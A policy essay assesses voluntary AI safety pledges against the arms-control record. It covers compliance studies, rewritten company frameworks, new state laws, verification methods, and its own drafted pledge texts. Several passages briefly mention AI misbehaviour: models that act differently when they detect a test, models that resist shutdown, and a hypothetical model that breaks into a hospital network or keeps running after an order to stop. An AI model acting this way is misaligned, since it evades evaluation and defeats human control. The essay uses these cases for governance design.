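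In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua (2026) reported in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* that the next exchange would take place that November. The White House also said November and called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

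The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he spoke first of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and finally of launching a "major military operation". Letting software choose targets in a battle already under way would break the first version but perhaps not the last.

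The written statements released after the talks do not include this agreement, so outsiders cannot tell which version Xi accepted. At the same meeting, Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Britain wants to go further when it chairs the G20 in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Its four aims are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check developers' work, and that AI serves the public good. The compact has no agreed text yet. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is to publish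 proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

### The Paris Call

Governments and companies signed the same text at a meeting hosted by Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society groups, and says the text remains open to others. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but drops one company, Sakana AI. China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, although Bessent took part in the discussion.

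The developers' most concrete promise is to have a way of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which an inspector could ask them to demonstrate. They also commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks. Their promise on outside testing is much weaker, because they will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that lets in few outside testers could argue that this is its existing practice.

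The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for serious incidents, but set no deadline for either. They saw value in strengthening existing reporting arrangements and in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but did not agree to create one. The list of urgent priorities in the Canadian version does not mention verification. The French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), mentions it but provides no procedure for it. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement, and Stanciuc pointed out that it set no shared limits on risk.

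### Promises by companies

Seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test models before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The other commitments covered reporting security flaws, labeling AI-generated content, publishing reports on what models can and cannot do, researching risks to society, and working on problems such as disease. The commitments had no reporting date and were to last until regulations covering much the same issues came into force.

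Each company that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 16 companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed. Four more had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last updated its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

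Each company chose its own thresholds, so two developers could keep the same promise while accepting very different risks. The companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments were involved in checking their work.

### Promises by researchers

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. More than 2,000 researchers and others signed, as did over 150 organisations, including Google DeepMind. They called on governments to pass laws against such weapons and promised not to take part in developing, making, trading or using them, so an individual researcher can break the pledge. However, someone who writes targeting software for a human operator could argue that the pledge does not apply. No organisation seems to have tracked what the signatories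 did afterwards.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026 and signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asks the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Unlike a pledge, it asks a government to act, so employees can sign it without changing their own work.

None of these pledges has a secretariat. The table compares their other features.

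| Pledge | Measurable promise | Reporting date | Review meeting | Outside checking | Condition on others' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | No | Further summits, but no duty to review | No | No |
| Military AI declaration, 2023 | In part | No | Discussions only | No | No |
| US–Chinese statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Yes, but hard to observe | No | No | No | None stated |
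| US–Chinese understanding on military AI, 2026 | Unclear without a text | No | A general AI dialogue | No | None stated |
| Manchester Compact (planned) | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted | Proposed | Not yet drafted |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Shutdown mechanisms | No | No | Where "appropriate" | No |
| White House commitments, 2023 | In part | No | No | Some outside testing | No, but they end when regulation replaces them |
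| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Published frameworks | February 2025 | No | Companies explain any outside role | No |
| Autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | No promise of conduct | No | No | No | No |

### What companies have done

At the Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed, separately from the Declaration, to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the UK's institute this access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary promises were enough, it replied that the new agreements in Seoul "speak for themselves". The companies had not agreed on when to give access or how much testers needed, so it was hard to say when a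 delay became a breach.

The fullest study of the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

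The scores measure how much evidence the companies gave the public, so a company that scored zero here may have guarded its weights well without saying so. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but a lack of public evidence is still a fair complaint because the commitments were meant to earn the public's trust. A company that describes its practices well but follows them badly could also score high.

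The deadline in the Seoul commitments seems to have had an effect. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI all published their first frameworks in the days before the Paris summit of February 2025, although xAI's was only a draft. In March 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. At least three of these, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, predated the Seoul summit. The other eight signatories had not kept the clearest promise in the text, and no government appears to have penalised them.

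Publishing a framework is also an easy commitment to meet. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the 12 documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored only 52 percent. The criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a company could score low without breaking its pledge. Still, the low scores suggest that companies could keep the pledge without changing very much.

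Neither study tests whether developers follow their frameworks when they have a model ready to sell. The evidence comes mostly from individual disputes. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 and published a first safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise of transparency. Google had described the March version as experimental. The commitments do not specify whether a public experimental release counts as deployment, and nobody was responsible for deciding. The parliamentarians had the better argument, since a model's risks depend on who can use it rather than on its label.

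### Rewritten frameworks

The Seoul commitments call for companies to keep reviewing their frameworks, so rewriting one is not in itself a breach. Whether it is depends on what the company removes. The three developers that had frameworks before Seoul have all rewritten them.

OpenAI published a new version of its framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion, such as the use of AI for political manipulation, as a risk under the framework and said its usage rules would deal with it instead. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that any such change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would announce the change. In November 2026, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now also requires safety cases, which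 are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough, and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release.

In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In September it expanded its treatment of models that might resist being shut down and added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI had just removed that kind of risk from its own framework.

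The largest retreat was by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would move ahead. It said it would still consider delaying if it was ahead of other developers and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, it added regular public risk reports and, in some cases, outside review of them.

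Anthropic's argument is serious, because rivals' conduct does affect how much good a pause would do. But the companies signed the Seoul commitments without making them conditional on what rivals did. Going ahead because rivals are doing so is hard to reconcile with a company's promise not to develop a model whose risks it considers intolerable. The frameworks have become more like arms control pledges that depend on reciprocity, except that the companies have no agreed way to check what their rivals are doing.

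### The summits after Bletchley

The Bletchley participants met again in 2024, fulfilling the only hope in their declaration that had a date, but the purpose of the later summits kept changing. The Australian government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) shows that the leaders of only ten countries and the European Union adopted the main text in Seoul. China was not among them. The declaration says that it builds on Bletchley, but the summit turned to new promises rather than reviewing progress on the old ones.

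The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that ministers in Seoul also agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks and expected an expert report on the science before the French summit. The experts delivered the report in January 2025, but governments at the Paris summit that February did not agree on thresholds. The summit's organisers gave more attention to investment and access to AI, and Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement.

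The Seoul signatories' safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit, so it was the natural place to review each company. The summit's published outcomes contain no such review, and private groups such as METR counted the companies that had met the deadline. A fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced another declaration and new company promises on sharing data about how people use AI and testing models in more languages. These promises did not follow on from the safety frameworks. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

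None of the four summits seems to have publicly examined how well each signatory had kept an earlier pledge. The closest thing to a review is the expert report, whose second edition, in February 2026, noted that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025. The report describes the state of the evidence but does not identify for governments which companies have broken a promise.

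### From pledge to law

Several promises have since become legal duties, mostly for the largest developers.

| Law | Date | Main duties for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Test the most capable models, assess and reduce severe risks, secure the models, report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
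| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The promise to publish a framework has moved most directly from voluntary pledge to law. California's law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computation. Each company still writes its own framework, but it can now face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to follow it. A company can still weaken its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

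In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. This dispute over what the framework required resembles the one over Gemini, except that the state's attorney general could take OpenAI to court.

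New York's fines also reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The voluntary pledges mostly lacked a required outside check.

Lawmakers have done less to turn the strongest promise made in Seoul into law. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. The European Union has come closer. Developers can show that they comply with its AI Act by following a code of practice, published in July 2025, under which they assess whether a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead. Most large American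 developers signed the code, though xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

These laws do not change the military pledges. The EU's act excludes AI systems used solely for military purposes, and the three state laws regulate developers, not armed forces. Whether a soldier must approve an attack chosen by software still depends on each country's military rules and its duties under the laws of war.

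## Which features could carry over to AI pledges

Most AI pledges lack the features that support the longer-lasting arms control commitments, but participants can add them to a political commitment at any time. Whether a feature would help depends partly on who made the pledge. A government can pass laws and watch a rival's data centres by satellite. A company controls only its own models, and a researcher can usually do little more than refuse to do the work or resign.

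### The anti-satellite test moratorium

The nearest case of companies joining a state's military pledge involves anti-satellite missile tests. In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,800 pieces of trackable debris. In April 2022, the United States promised not to conduct "destructive, direct-ascent" tests, in which a missile launched from Earth flies directly to a satellite and destroys it. Vice President Kamala Harris called on other countries to do the same, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022).

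That December the UN General Assembly backed the idea by 155 votes to 9. By January 2025, 37 other countries had made the promise, according to *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, a briefing from the Secure World Foundation, a US non-profit. But only one of them had done so since October 2023. Sarah Erickson, who contributed to the study by Bidgood and Revill, notes that the other major space powers have not reciprocated. China, India and Russia are the only other countries to have carried out such tests.

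The companies supported the moratorium in a separate document, the Secure World Foundation's *Space Industry Statement in Support of International Commitments*. By March 2025, 54 companies from 17 countries had signed it, including Amazon's satellite project, Iridium and Planet. They encouraged more countries to join the moratorium but promised nothing about their own conduct. SpaceX, which operates the most satellites, had not signed, and neither had large missile manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin.

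The moratorium also demands little of the states. The Secure World Foundation says that destructive tests have limited military use and that everyone can immediately tell who conducted one. The moratorium does not stop a state from developing an anti-satellite missile or using it in a war. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the United States could still test one against a simulated target. According to the Secure World Foundation's *ASATs, debris, EW… Global Counter-space Report* (2026), armed forces in current conflicts are using only non-destructive means against satellites, but China may have a new interceptor.

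Satellite companies gain whenever another state gives up testing, because debris threatens their property, but an AI developer that promises restraint may lose customers to a rival. Hospitals, banks and insurers resemble the satellite companies more closely, since a serious AI incident could hurt them and they have no frontier models to sell. Their support for a state pledge on AI would add some political pressure, though it would not restrain developers directly.

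### Seeing a rival's restraint in time

Reciprocity works only if each side notices a breach before the other has gained too much from it. With AI there may be little time for this, because developers can greatly improve their models within months. As a rough illustration, suppose each period of the repeated game is a month, d is 0.97, and the payoffs are T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. Restraint can then survive a detection delay of up to 22 months. The longest tolerable delay falls to nine months if a stronger model raises T to 9, and to two months if it raises T to 25.

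The calculation assumes that a cheater loses its advantage once the rival responds. If the cheater keeps a permanent lead that it values more than mutual restraint, even immediate detection will not deter it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, accepts that a leading country in this position would have no reason to agree to monitoring.

Daley therefore considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would each give advance warning of any training run above a set amount of computing power. European states similarly announce large military exercises without having to cancel them. The bargain is plausible if both governments expect the race to continue and neither thinks a small lead will last. They would also have to keep changing the threshold. If training methods became three times as efficient every year (a hypothetical rate), a model that needs 10^26 operations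 today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and a threshold of 10^26 would miss it.

Companies can see when a rival releases a model, but they usually can't see its training or how staff use it before release. A promise to publish safety results on the day of release is therefore easier to reciprocate than a promise to pause training. For example, anyone who looked for Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety results could see that Google was late in publishing them. Reciprocity helps individual researchers much less, because they seldom know what engineers elsewhere have refused to do.

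### Who may ask questions

Any government at the Helsinki review meetings could question another's record, because they had all signed the same text. States that sign an AI declaration could adopt the same rule fairly easily. Deciding who may question a company's record is more complicated. A rival company has an interest in finding fault and little access to evidence. A government can demand answers from a developer in its own country, but may prefer to protect it from foreign criticism.

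Independent groups often know the public record best. Four of them appear as signatories in the Prime Minister of Canada's version of the Paris Call, so they can reasonably question the other signatories. One of these groups could write a short record of each developer's conduct before a review meeting. Governments would then raise any doubts, and the developer would answer publicly. Groups that depend on developers for money or access to models should say so.

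Reviewers also need some leverage. In the late 1980s Western governments could offer the Soviet Union the talks on military security that it wanted. Governments reviewing AI companies could offer large contracts or easier access to their markets. Researchers have no comparable review meeting, although a professional association could organise one.

### What testing and records can show

Several kinds of verification could help with AI pledges, but each leaves something unseen.

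| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | What a model did in the tests and whether its safeguards stopped particular attacks | Abilities that the testers failed to bring out; models the company did not submit |
| Evaluators inside a company | How staff use unreleased models and whether managers follow the safety framework | Work the company hides from them |
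| Compute records | How much computing power a data centre used, and when | What the work was for and how capable the resulting model is |
| Data centre inspections | Whether the declared chips are there | Chips at undeclared sites |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false reports | Breaches in teams where nobody speaks up |

Outside testing is the most familiar way to check AI pledges, but failing to find a dangerous ability is poor evidence that a model lacks it. A better prompt or more time might have revealed it, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Evaluators inside a company can ask about such problems over months, but they depend on the company for access and may grow too close to the people they are checking.

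The methods also serve different purposes. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates verification within a state from verification between states. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme remains civilian, while arms control verification shows rivals whether each is keeping an agreed limit. People who write about AI often treat the two as the same. An American evaluator inside an American company might satisfy Congress, but Beijing would have little reason to trust the evaluator's report.

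Governments would therefore need evidence that the other side could check for itself. Under Daley's proposal, national law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical secretariat would compare these with inventories of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede that many of the ideal technical tools do not yet exist, but think physical inspections of data centres could often take their place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once. Some layers use either features built into chips or devices attached to them, and others rely on people, including whistleblowers.

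Daley argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Records detailed enough to prove how a company used its chips might also reveal its training methods. If the company removes the sensitive parts, inspectors have more doubt. Better AI tools could help inspectors detect cheating in the remaining data, but could also help them infer the secrets, so the company would want to remove still more.

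Negotiators have faced a simpler version of this choice before. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. The right number depended on how much doubt and how much risk of spying each government would accept, so scientists could not settle it. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the tests that needed intrusive inspection.

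A right to inspect may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected breach, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, no member has ever done so. Such a demand amounts to an accusation. Routine visits would suit AI companies better, because they would imply no particular suspicion and both sides would know what to expect.

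### Staff and national rules

Existing bodies already do part of what a secretariat for AI pledges would do. The Paris Call gives a role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which can help make test methods and results comparable between countries. The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023, has a reporting framework in which developers answer standard questions about their safety practices. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, officials updated the framework in May, but G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts from their 2026 summit.

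None of these bodies keeps a public list of each signatory's promises and their due dates. Two or three officials on loan from governments could maintain one. The American and Chinese governments would need even less for their planned channel on AI incidents, since each could name an office to receive the other's messages. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) points out that this channel has no means of verification or enforcement, and considers it a confidence-building measure rather than arms control.

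Enforcement through national law is the most promising feature to carry over to pledges that cover companies. As in the Missile Technology Control Regime, governments could agree on common guidelines and each apply them through its own reporting or licensing rules. They could start with a common definition of a serious incident and a single reporting deadline, which even California and New York do not share. Experts could then update an annex without reopening the whole agreement. The agreement would bind governments only politically, but a developer that hid an incident could be fined under national law.

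LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The missile regime suggests that governments can do both at once, because an international list gives national officials something to enforce.

### Competition law and investors

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict output, and a joint promise to delay new models could look like such an agreement. A safety motive may not be a defense, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. It would be legally safer for a government to impose the delay on every developer, so that none has to agree on it with a rival.

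Sharing warnings carries less legal risk. In 2014 American competition authorities said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law, because such information is usually technical, unlike prices or business plans. AI developers could likewise describe how an incident happened and leave out their release dates.

Investors may object if a company gives up revenue that its rivals then earn. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. This gives directors more freedom to keep a costly promise, but only shareholders can sue them for neglecting the public purpose. A legal duty on all large developers reduces the problem, because complying puts a company at less of a disadvantage to its competitors.

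### Rewriting the promise to share alerts

The signatories of the Paris Call want alerts about serious cyber and AI control incidents and about earlier signs of serious harm, according to the version from the Government of the Netherlands. They do not specify what counts as serious, who should receive the information or how soon. A version modelled on the rules for military exercises might read:

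> Each developer will name a government office in a participating state as its contact. It will notify this contact within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that someone has stolen a model's weights, or that one of its models has entered a computer system without permission, kept operating after an order to stop, or contributed to a death. It will send a full report within 15 days. The contact will pass the notice to all participating states within 24 hours. Any participating state may ask the developer about a notice, or about a suspected incident it was not notified of, and the developer will reply within 48 hours. If doubts remain, that state may call a meeting. Participants will review all late notices and unanswered questions every November, and will set the date of the next review before they finish.

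Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that a model it was testing has broken into a hospital's network. It must notify its contact by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and the other participating governments will know by 9 a.m. on Friday. If Norway sends a question at noon on Friday, the developer must answer by noon on Sunday. Its full report is due by 16 March. The Paris Call's signatories could not easily say that a developer who waited until April had broken its promise.

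Which incidents a pledge covers affects how easily outsiders can tell that a developer failed to report one. A hospital may discover a break-in from its own records, and its government can then ask why the developer reported nothing. When a model ignores an order to stop, perhaps only the company's staff will know, so that part of the pledge would depend on whistleblowers. Policymakers who signed the Paris Call have already promised whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation.

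Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Paris Call but the US government has not, so the wording lets a company name a contact in another country. OpenAI could name a British office, for example. This is clumsy but better than leaving the largest developers with nobody to notify. It would not help with Google or Meta, which have not signed.

Companies could still try to avoid the threshold, as armies did by planning exercises just below the limit for notification. The draft leaves out break-ins that a company stops at the last moment, although these might be useful warnings. Lowering the threshold would produce more notices than small governments could read, so participants would do better to start with a short list and revise it each November. Developers may also fear that a notice will become evidence in a lawsuit. Governments could protect the notice but still let courts investigate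 the incident.

### A pledge for one researcher

A researcher's pledge can use the same five elements, but nobody can inspect whether the researcher has kept it. Colleagues at other companies have no access to the work, and confidentiality agreements may stop the researcher from describing it. The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons also left unclear whether it covered software for a human operator. A more precise version might read:

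> I will not design, train or test software that selects people as targets and attacks them without a human approving each attack. If an employer asks me to do this, I will refuse within seven days. Every January I will tell the registrar whether I have kept this pledge, without revealing confidential work. If the registrar asks whether I still understand and accept this pledge's terms, I will reply within 30 days. The pledge ends after three years unless I renew it.

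A professional association could keep the register and publish how many signatories had renewed, withdrawn or failed to reply. It would need their personal contact details, because researchers change employers. An expiry date makes each pledge less durable, but it stops the total from including people who have forgotten they signed.

A researcher could still lie, and an employer could give the work to someone else. Collective refusal is more effective. In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew the contract. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but employees had no continuing means of enforcing that promise, and the company dropped it in February 2025.

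The whistleblower channels in the Paris Call would help only some of these researchers. They are for concerns about "systemic risks", so they may not protect someone who refuses lawful weapons work. An employment contract with a right to request other duties would give a researcher more practical protection than the pledge.

### Is arms control the right comparison?

Critics of the comparison first point to differences in the technology. Making a nuclear weapon requires plutonium or enriched uranium, both of which are scarce. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent. Advanced chips come closest, since a few companies dominate their production, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers into China. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Anyone with enough storage can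 copy a trained model, and a developer cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

This is a strong argument against promising to stop the spread of AI in general, but governments can make narrower promises. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers who draw on arms control often propose limits on specific military uses, and suggest transparency and confidence-building measures where formal verification is too difficult. A government can count data centres and reported incidents even if it cannot count copies of a model. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreement may be easier where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than elsewhere in either field. The project behind it aims to identify measures that both Beijing and different political leaders in Washington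 might accept.

Private ownership is another difficulty, because the heads of AI companies decide when to release their models, whereas generals do not usually need a company's permission to order or cancel a missile test. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares these executives' power with an American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, but notes that the harm from a model would come later, through people who misuse it. Licensing offers a partial answer, since governments already use it to control sales of missile parts, which private companies also make. It would be harder to apply to AI, however, because a company can deploy a model widely inside its own business without selling it to anyone.

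The comparison may also make weak pledges sound more serious than they are. AI Frontiers warns that nuclear models could distract governments from more practical work, and favors standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. But agreeing on what counts as an AI incident is a standards task, and a political pledge could set a deadline for it. Supporters of "anticipatory arms control", described in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026), also want governments and AI companies to act before today's choices limit later options.

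A close comparison with arms control makes the AI pledges look worse, though a loose one could flatter them. Even the voluntary Helsinki notice rule of 1975 set a threshold and a deadline, while the Paris Call's promise on alerts has neither.
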